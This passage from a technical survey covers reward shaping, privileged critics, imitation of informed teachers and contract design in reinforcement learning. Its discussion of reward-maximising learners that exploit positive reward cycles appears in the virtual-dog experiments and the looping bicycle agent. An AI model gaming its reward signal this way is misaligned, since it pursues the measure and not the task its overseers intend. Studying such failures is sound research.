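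Stopping the adjustments also causes problems. A phone's low estimate of channel A remains after the cuts that produced it end, but a message about a hidden state is out of date as soon as the state changes, and an agent that relies on messages may infer something from their absence. The table compares two ways of teaching the agent whose own reward is always 0.5, assuming that the agent has memory and that its policy stops changing once the adjustments end.

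| Adjustment | System reward per two rounds | Average total adjustment | System reward after adjustments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 off for each mismatch | 1.7 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 added for each match | 1.7 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

Both schemes carry the same information. Under the first, an unadjusted 0.5 means that the last action was correct, so without adjustments the agent goes left and stays there. Under the second, 0.5 means that the action was wrong, so without adjustments the agent goes left, then switches to right every time, and does worse than if it had never learned to read the signal. Under either scheme, an agent that keeps learning will eventually find that its rewards no longer depend on its actions, and it may drift back towards the 1.0 of an agent that tosses a coin.

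### How people use rewards

Human principals seem inclined to treat rewards as messages even when the learner does not. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs on a nine-tile grid. The dog had to follow a path from one corner to a house in the opposite corner without entering a garden. For each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

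The test relies on a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. Suppose an owner praises a dog for every step towards the house but punishes steps back too little to cancel the praise. A dog that understands praise as "correct" will still reach the house, but one that only wants to maximise praise will walk back and forth along the path and never go in. A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid these cycles or remove them when they appear. Potential-based shaping, described in the next section, prevents them.

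In the first experiment, each participant judged 24 separate moves by different dogs, and 36 of the 39 participants created at least one positive cycle. One six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned the dog 1.20 on average. The result hardly changed when Ho and colleagues replaced the mixed scale with purely physical or purely verbal feedback. In a later experiment, a single dog improved over time and then performed perfectly for seven days. Participants lowered their rewards, and the gain from this loop became indistinguishable from zero, although they still rewarded the intermediate steps.

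The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in which 540 people trained programs that actually learned. Some programs maximised the rewards. Others treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted, giving each possible target policy a probability and updating it after each response. This resembles a belief update in which the hidden quantity is the teacher's target instead of the state. Participants could teach all the programs to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the feedback-interpreting programs to go into the house. The reward maximisers tended to collect praise on the path, and people did not reduce the rewards these programs were exploiting. Simulated teachers that rewarded mainly the final step succeeded with every type of program, so the reward maximisers could be taught.

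These results leave little doubt that people's rewards suit a reward maximiser badly, but it is less certain that people always intend those rewards as messages about individual actions. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 16 rewarded almost any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Neither hypothesis had predicted this second pattern. Some people may also have noticed the loops without knowing how to fix them. The dogs saw the whole grid, so the experiments examine what people try to convey about a task and do not test whether people can reveal a hidden state through rewards.

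Other research fits the idea of feedback as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment to work equally well whether it takes something from the recipient or only communicates disapproval. A punishment that only communicates disapproval would have no effect on a phone that only maximises its reward. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two algorithms that learn from human trainers and treat feedback as a discrete message instead of a number to maximise. The algorithms also take the trainer's strategy into account, because some trainers mean something by giving no feedback.

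## Using the full view to shape rewards during training

People praised Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs along the path to help them learn an existing task, but the praise could create a new task, collecting praise. A principal can avoid this by giving every state a score and basing the extra reward only on changes in that score. This technique, called potential-based shaping, suits a principal that shares the agent's goal and wants to use its better view to speed up learning. It doesn't help the base station, which needs to change what the phone prefers. The phone's problem is a bandit with a single state, so shaping adds the same amount to the reward for every channel.

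### Why the added rewards cancel

The principal chooses a score $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the principal adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. In the four-square corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the principal could use the values of the best policy as scores, which are 0.9 for square 1 and 1 for square 2. A step west from square 2 then gets $0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$ at once, while a step east from square 1 gets $0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$. Without shaping, both steps get 0, so the agent learns the difference only later.

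Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every score in between appears twice, once with each sign. If terminal states score zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. For the dog, a loop that ends where it began would earn nothing extra if there is no discounting.

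Shaping rewards can lead an agent away from its goal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) cites the example of an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in a loop, collecting the same shaping reward again and again.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that the rule about terminal states matters. Suppose an agent can leave through an exit worth 1 or an exit worth 0.8, and the principal scores the first exit 0 and the second 0.5. Without discounting, the second exit now brings 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the agent prefers it.

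A poor score slows learning but does not change the goal. Müller and Kudenko rely on this when they use a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to label which of two pictures shows a robot closer to its goal. They fit a score to these labels and report faster learning in simulated manipulation tasks, although the small model's labels are less accurate than a large one's. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 in their tasks, so they cap the score at 0.9, which keeps the reward for the final step positive.

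The principal may also change its scores during training, as long as the number it subtracts when the agent leaves a state is the one it added when the agent arrived. It can therefore improve the scores as it learns more, or shrink them to zero before it stops adjusting rewards.

Scores that depend on the action as well as the state are riskier. The term left after the cancellation is then $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses. An agent that doesn't know about the shaping cannot do that. An earlier method was meant to avoid the problem by starting all such scores at zero and learning them from a teacher's advice during training. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this fails because the remaining term depends on the current score, which moves away from zero as training proceeds. When they corrected the method, good advice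 no longer sped up learning. Their replacement pushes the agent's choices directly towards the advice and gradually removes the push, which a principal that controls only rewards cannot do.

### Scoring a state the agent cannot see

Nothing in the cancellation depends on what the agent observes. Let $h_t$ be the full state, including the hidden part, and let the principal score that. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $J'(\pi)$ the total with shaping, then

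$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(h_0)\bigr]$$

for every policy, whether it uses the full state, the latest observation or a long memory. The best observation-based policy is still the best one after shaping. It is also no better than before, so the limit on what such an agent can earn remains.

The argument assumes that the agent does not use its rewards as an input when it acts. Suppose, in the example where the hidden state is left with probability 0.7 and lasts for two rounds, that the environment gives the reward for both rounds only at the end. The principal scores the left state 0.5 and the right state 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward after the first round is then $-0.05$ if the state is left and 0 if it is right. An agent that reads its last reward can learn the state from it and match the state in the second round, which raises its average total from 1.4 to 1.7. When the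 shaping stops after training, the first reward is always 0. The agent then acts as if the state were right in every second round, and its average total falls to 1.0.

The guarantee covers the total reward of whole policies, but shaping can still change what a Q-learner learns, because the learner builds its estimates one step at a time and pools states that look alike. Consider again the two doors that lead to identical-looking corridors, with a prize of 2 in the first corridor. Suppose there is no discounting and the principal scores the first corridor 2 and the second 0. Choosing the first door then brings an immediate reward 2 higher than choosing the second. Inside the corridors the shaped rewards are $2 - 2 = 0$ and 0, so a single value fits both, and the learner picks the first door.

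If the principal mixes up the corridors, the second door gives an immediate reward 2 higher than the first. The correction comes later, inside the corridor, but the learner averages it into the single value that both doors share, so it prefers the second door by 2 however long it trains. A learner that compares the total rewards of whole episodes would not make this mistake. For a one-step learner with a partial view, accurate hidden-state scores can help more than the proof guarantees, and inaccurate ones can do lasting harm.

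### The penalty for looking around

Scores that are accurate for somebody who sees everything can mislead an agent that doesn't. In a small maze, for example, one step forward from the start leads to a junction with a left and a right arm. A prize of 1 is equally likely to be at the end of either arm, and a sign one step behind the start shows which. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, and there is no discounting.

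An agent that goes straight ahead and guesses makes two moves and finds the prize half the time, so it earns $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ on average. An agent that reads the sign first and remembers it makes four moves and always finds the prize, so it earns 0.6. But the principal knows where the prize is and would never go to the sign. Its values are 0.8 at the start, 0.9 at the junction and 0.7 at the sign. The table shows the rewards when the principal uses these values as scores.

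| Move | Environment's reward | Change in score | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to junction | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Start to sign | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sign to start | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Junction to the arm with the prize | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Junction to the empty arm | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1 |

Shaping lowers both totals by 0.8, to an average of −0.5 for guessing and −0.2 for reading the sign, so reading the sign is still better by 0.3. But shaping changes the timing of the rewards. The first step earned −0.1 in either direction before shaping, and now earns −0.2 towards the sign and 0 towards the junction. The penalty for not reading the sign comes only at the junction, where half the agent's guesses earn −1, so an agent that looks only a short way ahead will skip the sign.

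An agent does not always fall into the trap when gathering information lowers its reward. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a version of the classic tiger problem with two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives 0, and listening gives −0.1 and reveals which door is right. When the informed teacher's values are used as scores, listening gets −0.1 and a blind guess averages −0.5, so even a short-sighted agent prefers to listen. Without shaping, it would compare −0.1 with 0.5 and guess. In the maze, the alternative to looking is a step forward that seems harmless, and the penalty for guessing comes too late to affect a short-sighted agent's choice.

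The principal can fix the rewards in the maze by scoring what the agent knows as well as where it is. These scores cancel in the same way. For an agent that has not read the sign, the start scores 0.6 and the junction 0.5, since the best move at the junction is to turn back and read the sign. The sign scores 0.7. The step towards the sign then gets $-0.1 + 0.7 - 0.6 = 0$ and the step towards the junction gets $-0.1 + 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the step towards the sign now gets the higher reward, the reverse of before. To compute these scores, the principal has to know what the agent can observe and remember, as well as see the full state.

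Shaping incurs the adjustment costs of Yang and colleagues because these depend on the size of each adjustment, even though the adjustments cancel. In the table, an agent that reads the sign receives adjustments of size 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which total 1.2 per episode.

### Critics that see the full state

The most common use of a full view in training is inside the learning algorithm. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values used to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use privileged information, such as the full state of a simulator. This method is called asymmetric actor-critic.

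The simplest estimate of how much better an action was than expected, its advantage, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is exactly the reward shaped with the critic's value as the score. An informed critic can therefore set the same trap as an informed principal. How badly depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks. A widely used estimate adds up later terms with shrinking weights:

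$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the values cancel as in the shaping proof, leaving the total reward minus $V(s_t)$. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ doesn't change which action looks best. In the maze, with the principal's values in the critic, reading the sign and then using it has an estimated advantage of −0.2, while guessing without reading it has $-0.5\lambda$. Guessing therefore looks better whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.4. At 0.95, a typical setting, guessing has an estimated advantage of −0.475, so reading the sign looks clearly better.

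The same cancellation limits how much shaping can help. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, point out that methods such as PPO usually add up rewards over many steps, so the shaping terms cancel out and do little for learning. They instead use SAC, which learns from single steps.

A trained critic estimates the value of the agent's current policy rather than the best informed one, which causes a further problem if its only input is the state. Suppose the agent in the maze always reads the sign. It passes through the start twice, and its expected return from there is 0.6 the first time and 0.8 the second. A critic that is given the agent's position and the prize's location, but not the agent's memory, must assign both visits the same value, about 0.7. The one-step estimate of the advantage is then −0.1 for stepping to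 the sign and +0.1 for stepping straight to the junction, while the true advantages are 0 and −0.3. Training on these estimates would discourage the agent from reading the sign, even though reading it leads to a higher expected return.

In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirm that state-only critics are biased in this way and give the critic the agent's history along with the state. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the plain method can still need more episodes than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even when observations are reasonably informative. The method does little computing per episode, so it needs a great many episodes on problems that require a great deal of computing.

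Their remedy is to update the policy for every short history at once, using the critic's values averaged over the states that the agent should consider possible:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Bigl(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\bigl[Q(z,s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the recent history, $b(z)$ is an approximate belief learned with the help of the true states, and $\eta$ is a step size. The number of episodes is then polynomial, and the computing time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Training uses the full view both to learn the belief and to score the agent's actions.

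Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without a privileged critic on 28 movement tasks with seven simulated bodies, such as an ant and a humanoid. The learner could not see velocities and received noisy observations, while the critic saw everything. They ran each method 10 times per movement task and three times on each of 15 games and control tasks from POPGym, a collection that tests memory. The privileged critic generally helped on both sets, but less on the memory tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that such critics may not be very useful for memory. Another possible reason is that they used $\lambda = 0.95$ for the movement tasks but $\lambda = 1$ for the memory tasks. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic could reduce noise in the estimates but had little other influence.

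Li and colleagues also tested direct shaping with a method called ELF, in which one policy imitates an informed teacher and a second learns from rewards shaped with the first one's values. ELF did worse than a privileged critic, even in a variant whose scores used the full state. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way ELF divides its experience between the two policies. The second policy also learned by PPO, so most of the shaping would have cancelled anyway. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what shaping can do for a one-step learner.

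### Teachers that show what to do

A teacher with a full view can also demonstrate actions for the agent to copy. This requires more access than the principal has in Yang's model, but it is the main alternative to adjusting rewards, and it fails in different ways.

In Li and colleagues' tiger problem, the teacher knows the correct door and never listens. An agent that copies it learns to open each door half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and never discovers that listening first would bring 0.9. Copying can fail even when the agent has no way to gather information. In a second version without listening, the reward is 2 for correctly opening the left door and 1 for correctly opening the right. The copying agent still opens each door half the time and averages 0.75, while always opening the left door would average 1. The teacher's actions don't show how much each choice is worth, but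 rewards do, and shaping keeps that information in the total reward.

Cai and colleagues prove that in some one-step problems with two states and two actions, an agent that copies an informed expert loses nearly $(1-g)/4$ compared with the best it could do, however much data it has. Here $g$ measures how well observations separate the states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With rewards between 0 and 1 and $g = 0.2$, the loss is nearly 0.2.

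Copying the expert is safe when the agent can always work out the state. Cai and colleagues call this the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. The agent can learn this decoding rule from training data that include the true states, then apply the expert's policy to the decoded state. This requires only polynomial amounts of data and computing time. If the agent decodes any state wrongly in at most 1% of 20-step episodes, it loses on average at most 0.2 of a possible reward of 20. The maze doesn't meet the condition, because the view from the start is the same wherever the prize is.

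Guided Policy Optimization, proposed by Li and colleagues, keeps the teacher's policy close to one the agent can imitate. A guider with the full view acts in the environment and improves by reinforcement learning. The learner copies it using only its own observations. The guider then resets to the learner's policy, and the cycle repeats. In the second door problem, suppose the guider and learner both open the left door half the time. Because a correct left door earns twice the reward of a correct right door, the guider's update is larger when the left door is correct. It might now go left 60% of the time when the left door is correct and 45% of the time when the right door is. The learner copies the average, 52.5%, which moves it towards the best policy for an agent that cannot tell which door is correct. Li and colleagues prove that, in its ideal form, the cycle gives the learner the same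 update as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The practical versions only keep the guider close to the learner, and most also train the learner on rewards. On the movement tasks, the two main versions generally ranked first and second, ahead of PPO with a privileged critic. Methods that copied a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the seven bodies and got worse as the noise increased. The new method took 10 to 20% longer per step than PPO with a privileged critic. It did worse than plain PPO on a hard counting game, where the learner's memory could not hold the information the guider had.

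Some of its lead comes from the better experience that the guider collects. A principal that only adjusts rewards cannot act, so it cannot collect such experience for its agent. In a test on the humanoid, Li and colleagues switched off the copying and trained the learner only on rewards, using the guider's experience. The learner still did better than with a privileged critic alone.

The robot experiment in *PriPG-RL* also depends on a full view during training. A four-legged robot has to cross an arena with six obstacles. The learner receives only its own position and the goal's, while a planner knows where the obstacles are. For the first 100,000 steps, the planner's actions replace the learner's, and the learner copies them. Later the learner acts alone, and training weakens the copying wherever the learner's critic rates the planner's action no better than the learner's own.

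All five training runs ended with a success rate of 100%. An earlier method for combining SAC with a planner averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 48 points, so some runs probably succeeded nearly always and others hardly ever. SAC and PPO without a planner failed. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so a learner that knows its position can memorise a safe route without having to find out where anything is. The experiment shows that a planner can help a learner through a difficult search, but not whether the learner can cope with a hidden state that changes.

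### Shaping from a better-informed demonstrator's records

Sometimes the full view is available only indirectly, through old records of a demonstrator who did the task with good sensors. The records contain only what the new agent's cheaper sensors would show. Juliani and colleagues use such records to build scores for reward shaping.

The demonstrator's choices depended on things missing from the records. If it took a risky action only when it could see that the risk was low, the records will make the action look safer than it would be for an agent that cannot see the risk. A missing factor that influences both the choice and the result is called an unobserved confounder. More data of the same kind will not remove the error it causes.

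Juliani and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the value of each state:

$$\bar V(s) = \max_x \Bigl[ P(x \mid s)\bigl(\tilde R(s,x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar V(s')]\bigr) + \bigl(1 - P(x \mid s)\bigr)\bigl(b + \gamma \max_{s'} \bar V(s')\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The formula uses the recorded reward $\tilde R$ and the recorded next states for the share of visits $P(x \mid s)$ in which the demonstrator took action $x$. For the remaining visits, it assumes the largest possible reward $b$ and the best possible next state. Suppose the demonstrator took an action on 60% of its visits to a state and earned 0.7 on average, rewards never exceed 1, and the episode then ends. The bound for that action is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.82$. Such an optimistic estimate could mislead the agent if used as a reward, but using it as a score cannot change which policy is best. The scores also depend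 only on what the new agent observes, so they reveal no hidden information.

They tested the method with SAC on 18 versions of simulated robot tasks, each with one or more observations removed. The table shows the best average return for some of these versions, with the full-view figures as a rough reference.

| Robot and missing observations | SAC, no shaping | SAC, shaping | SAC with memory | SAC, full view |
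|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 | 3,500 |
| Hopper, torso and joint angles | 304 | 305 | 460 | 3,500 |
| Hopper, four angular velocities | 372 | 1,442 | 3,468 | 3,500 |
| Half-cheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 2,055 | 7,957 | 12,400 |
| Walker, forward velocity | 3,640 | 4,295 | 1,105 | 4,050 |
| Ant, one angular velocity of the torso | 3,750 | 2,963 | 1,225 | 4,000 |

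Shaping raised the return by 29% on average over the 18 versions, but much of that came from the hopper without angular velocities. Excluding that version, the average gain is 14%. The median over all 18 is 9%, and the gain exceeded 10% in seven. Many of the individual gains are uncertain because each version had five runs and the results differed widely between runs. Shaping with scores from two methods that ignore confounding did slightly worse on average than no shaping, which supports using the cautious bound.

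The theory also does not fully cover the experiments. The bound assumes that the hidden factor is drawn independently at every step, but a joint's angle depends on its previous angle. The practical algorithm also approximates several parts of the formula.

The agents with memory, which received no shaping, did far better than the shaped agents on the half-cheetah and on the hopper without angular velocities, but far worse on the walker and the ant. A robot that remembers its recent positions can work out how fast it is moving. Shaping cannot give it that information while it acts, so a shaped agent without memory can do no better than its current observation allows. Memory raises that limit but makes learning harder, and in the walker and ant tasks the agents with memory never learned a useful policy. Juliani and colleagues did not test an agent with both memory and shaping.

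## Openly offered payments instead of hidden adjustments

A shopping platform that steers its sellers with bonuses could publish the rule behind those bonuses instead of changing them quietly. Sellers could then use the rule to work out which behaviour earns them most and plan for the whole season, rather than learning by trial and error. Economists call such a payment rule a contract.

Contract theory also usually doesn't assume that the principal sees every action. The platform sees a seller's sales but must guess the seller's effort, so it pays for outcomes and lets the seller choose how to act. In this setting, the principal is the one with a partial view. A hidden action differs from a hidden state because both parties may know the state fully while only the agent knows what it did.

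### Three conditions on a payment

A contract has to make the intended action at least as good for the agent as any other, which economists call incentive compatibility. It has to leave the agent at least as well off as it would be if it refused, which is the participation condition. And under limited liability the payments cannot be negative, so the agent never owes the principal anything. If $b(s,s')$ is the payment when the state moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $a^*$ is the intended action, the three conditions are

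$$Q^A(s,a^*) \ge Q^A(s,a) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad V^A(s) \ge 0, \qquad b(s,s') \ge 0$$

where $Q^A$ and $V^A$ add up the payments the agent expects and subtract the costs of its actions.

In an example from *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the agent can either work, at a cost of 0.8, or make no effort, at no cost. It succeeds 90% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Each success is worth 14/9, about 1.56, to the principal. Without a contract, the agent makes no effort, and the principal gets 0.16 on average.

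If the principal pays $b$ for a success, the agent works when $0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$, so $b$ must be at least 1. At $b = 1$, the principal earns $0.9 \times (14/9 - 1) = 0.5$ and the agent earns $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, which is more than the participation condition requires. A principal that could see the agent work would pay it 0.8 and keep 0.6. A principal that could pay 0.9 for a success and fine the agent 0.1 for a failure would also pay 0.8 on average and keep 0.6. The agent gets its extra 0.1 because its action is hidden and the principal cannot fine it.

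The principal announces the rule first, and the agent then responds with whatever is best for itself, so the principal must predict that response before choosing the rule. This is called a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

### Threats and the alternating algorithm

In the second step of Ivanov's example, the agent faces the same choice again, but its state depends on whether the first step ended in success or failure. If the principal offers 1 for a success at each step, the principal earns 1.0 in total and the agent earns 0.2.

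Suppose the principal announces beforehand that it will offer nothing in the second step if the first one fails. A first success is now also worth the 0.1 that the agent can earn later, so the principal can cut the first payment to 0.9. It loses a little because the agent makes less effort after a failure, but its total rises to about 1.056. However, the principal won't want to carry out the threat, because after a failure it would earn 0.5 by offering the contract and only 0.16 by refusing.

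An agent that expects the principal to give in will ignore the threat. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is the best available from every point onwards, which rules out empty threats. The principal can do worse in such an equilibrium, as it does here, than if it could bind itself to its plan.

The algorithm alternates between solving the agent's problem and the principal's, each of which is an ordinary MDP. It starts from any payment rule, such as paying nothing, and works out how the agent would respond to every payment the principal might offer, assuming that the current rule applies afterwards. It then holds the agent's policy fixed and finds the principal's best rule against it. The first round finds the correct payments for the last step, because no step follows it. Each further round finds the correct payments one step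 earlier, so a process of $T$ steps needs at most $T+1$ rounds.

For large problems, Ivanov and colleagues solve both halves with Q-learning on neural networks. The principal learns which action to recommend in each state, and a linear program finds the smallest payments that make the agent prefer that action. Training uses the agent's own estimated values, which a base station would not have. They then test the trained payment rule on an agent whose values are hidden from the principal.

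Paying slightly too little can cost the principal far more than paying slightly too much. In the one-step example, a payment of 0.99 instead of 1 makes the agent coast and cuts the principal's earnings from 0.5 to 0.06, while a payment of 1.01 reduces them by less than 0.01. Ivanov and colleagues call adding such a small extra payment nudging and prove that it limits the loss. In randomly generated decision trees, the learned rule came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without nudging, although it recommended the best action in only about 90% of the states. Its mistakes were probably in states that the agent seldom reached or that had little effect on the result.

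The experiments also included a two-agent game, the Coin Game, played on a seven-by-seven grid. A red and a blue player collect red and blue coins for 50 steps, earning 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Each player earns the most by taking every coin it can, but their combined reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal wants to maximise this total and pays each player according to what both do. To make the outcome robust, it looks for payments that make following its recommendation each player's best choice, whatever the other does.

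The players reached the cooperative total, and the payments came to just over 30% of it. New players trained from scratch under the finished rule did about as well and followed the recommendations in 80 to 90% of states. Paying out the same share of the total as a fixed percentage of the players' earnings worked much worse, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the principal needed a form of nudging to do well. The principal's objective weighted a unit of the players' reward ten times as heavily as a unit of payment. If the two had counted equally, a principal spending 30% of the total might have scored higher by allowing some grabbing.

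### When the payment depends only on the current state

A threat can work in Ivanov's example because success and failure lead to different states, but in many problems both lead back to the same state. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows what the principal loses in that case if its payments depend only on the current state and the step.

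In their example, the agent first chooses between an effort that costs it 0.25 and brings the principal 1, and an easy option that costs and brings nothing. Both lead to the same state, where the principal wants a second effort that costs the agent 0.5 and brings the principal 2. A cheaper action costs the agent 0.125 and produces the good outcome half the time, so the principal must pay 0.75 for that outcome to get the agent to choose the second effort instead. This leaves the agent 0.25 after the cost of its effort.

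| | Payment for the first effort | Payment for the second | Principal's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the current state | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Also depends on the first choice | 0 | 0.75 after the first effort, otherwise 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The principal has to leave the agent a surplus of 0.25 on the second task in any case. If the payment rule has memory, the principal can make that surplus conditional on the first effort and doesn't have to pay for that effort separately. Without memory, the rule pays the 0.75 regardless of how the agent reached the second task, so the principal has to reward the first effort too.

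Bollini and colleagues prove that finding even a close approximation to the best rule that ignores the past is NP-hard, while a near-optimal rule with memory can be found in polynomial time. Instead of the whole history, the principal stores one number, a promise of how much the agent can still expect to earn. In the example, the promise is 0 at the start, 0.25 after the first effort and 0 after the easy option. At each step, the principal chooses payments and new promises whose expected total, minus the agent's costs, equals the current promise. The method suits only a principal that can bind itself, because breaking a promise would bring back the problem of empty threats.

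The calculation first produces a rule under which the agent could still gain a small amount $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. To repair this, Bollini and colleagues replace each payment $p$ by

$$p' = (1-\sqrt{\varepsilon})\,p + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,r$$

where $r$ is the principal's own reward for that outcome. The agent now holds a small share in the principal's success, so any remaining departures from the recommendations do limited harm. Over $H$ steps the repair costs the principal at most $(H+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With three steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is 0.04.

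### Private knowledge on both sides

In the contract models so far, only the action is hidden, and both parties see the state. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this choice in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* because planning would be intractable if either party saw only part of the state, and they leave that case open. Ivanov and colleagues also leave settings where the parties observe different things for later work.

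When the state is visible, Wu and colleagues work backwards from the last step. For each state, they find the cheapest payments that induce each action, then pick the action that leaves the principal with the most. They describe the result as the optimal rule for a principal that commits in advance. But their calculation never uses a threat, so in Ivanov's two-step example it would give 1.0 instead of 1.056. Bollini and colleagues accordingly class it with Ivanov's equilibrium. When the principal must learn how actions lead to outcomes but knows the agent's costs, Wu and colleagues prove, under several technical assumptions, that its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. If it does not know the costs, their bound for one-step problems with hidden actions is $T^{2/3}$.

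*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) covers the harder case in which neither party sees the state directly and each gets private observations. At every step, the agent reports what it has observed, truthfully or not, and the principal recommends an action. Both then act at the same time. The principal commits in advance to a rule for its recommendations and its own actions. The model includes the case in which the principal only observes and the agent acts, which economists call information design. The roles are divided the same way in the phone network, but with reward adjustments instead of recommendations.

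In the earlier example with a left state (probability 0.7) and a right state (0.3), both parties wanted the agent to match the state, and no reward adjustment could raise the average above 0.7. Recommending the matching action raises it to 1.

Now suppose the agent still earns 1 for a match, but the principal earns 1 whenever the agent goes right.

| What the principal recommends | Agent's average reward | Share of rounds in which it goes right |
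|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0 |
| The action that matches the state | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Right in every right state and in 3/7 of left states, otherwise left | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Under the last rule, a recommendation to go right is correct exactly half the time, so the agent loses nothing by following it. If the principal recommended right any more often, the agent would do better to ignore the recommendation. The rule works only if the principal commits to it. Otherwise, the principal would always recommend right when it saw that the state was left, and an agent that knew this would stop following its recommendations.

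Paying the agent to go right every time would cost the principal 0.4 per round, the difference between 0.7 and 0.3, and would also leave the principal with 0.6. If each move to the right were worth 2 to the principal, it would be left with 1.6 using payments and 1.2 using recommendations. Giving information is free, but it can change the agent's choice only to the extent that the agent is unsure about the state. Gan's model has no separate payments, although one of the principal's actions could represent a payment from a fixed list.

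The general problem is PSPACE-hard, even if the principal sees everything. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. Gan and colleagues therefore add a condition they call hindsight observability, under which both parties learn the state and everything that happened in a step once it ends. Under this condition, their algorithm can compute a rule within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$.

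Their algorithm works backwards, as Ben-Porat's did for bonuses, to find which pairs of future totals, one for each party, the principal can achieve. This set depends only on the latest state and actions, so the algorithm doesn't have to go through every possible history. During play, the principal aims for one pair, picks recommendations that lead to it, and chooses a new pair after seeing what happened. The agent's total in the pair serves the same purpose as Bollini's promise.

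If the parties must also learn how the environment changes, regret for both grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes, so halving the average regret per episode takes about eight times as many episodes. The method relies on the agent to report truthfully and follow recommendations throughout, even though it might gain a little by departing from them.

The efficient algorithm relies on hindsight, so it covers only knowledge that stays private for a single step. This is a strong assumption, because the agents with hidden states in earlier sections often stayed uncertain for many steps. In the corridor of identical squares, an agent that learned its true position after each move would be lost at most once. A base station would have to tell every phone, after every slot, about interference on the far side of the cell.

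### An agent with the wrong model

An agent can see the state and still misunderstand how the world works. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study a principal that knows the true probabilities of moving between states, $\mu^P$, while the agent plans with a different set, $\mu^A$. The principal also knows the cost $c$ of every action. To get the agent to take action $a$ in state $s$ as cheaply as possible, it solves this linear program, leaving out the subscripts for the step:

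$$\min_{b \ge 0} \; \sum_{s'} \mu^P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s,s')$$

subject to, for every other action $a'$,

$$-c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \mu^A(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[V^A(s') + b(s,s')\bigr] \;\ge\; -c(s,a') + \sum_{s'} \mu^A(s' \mid s,a')\bigl[V^A(s') + b(s,s')\bigr]$$

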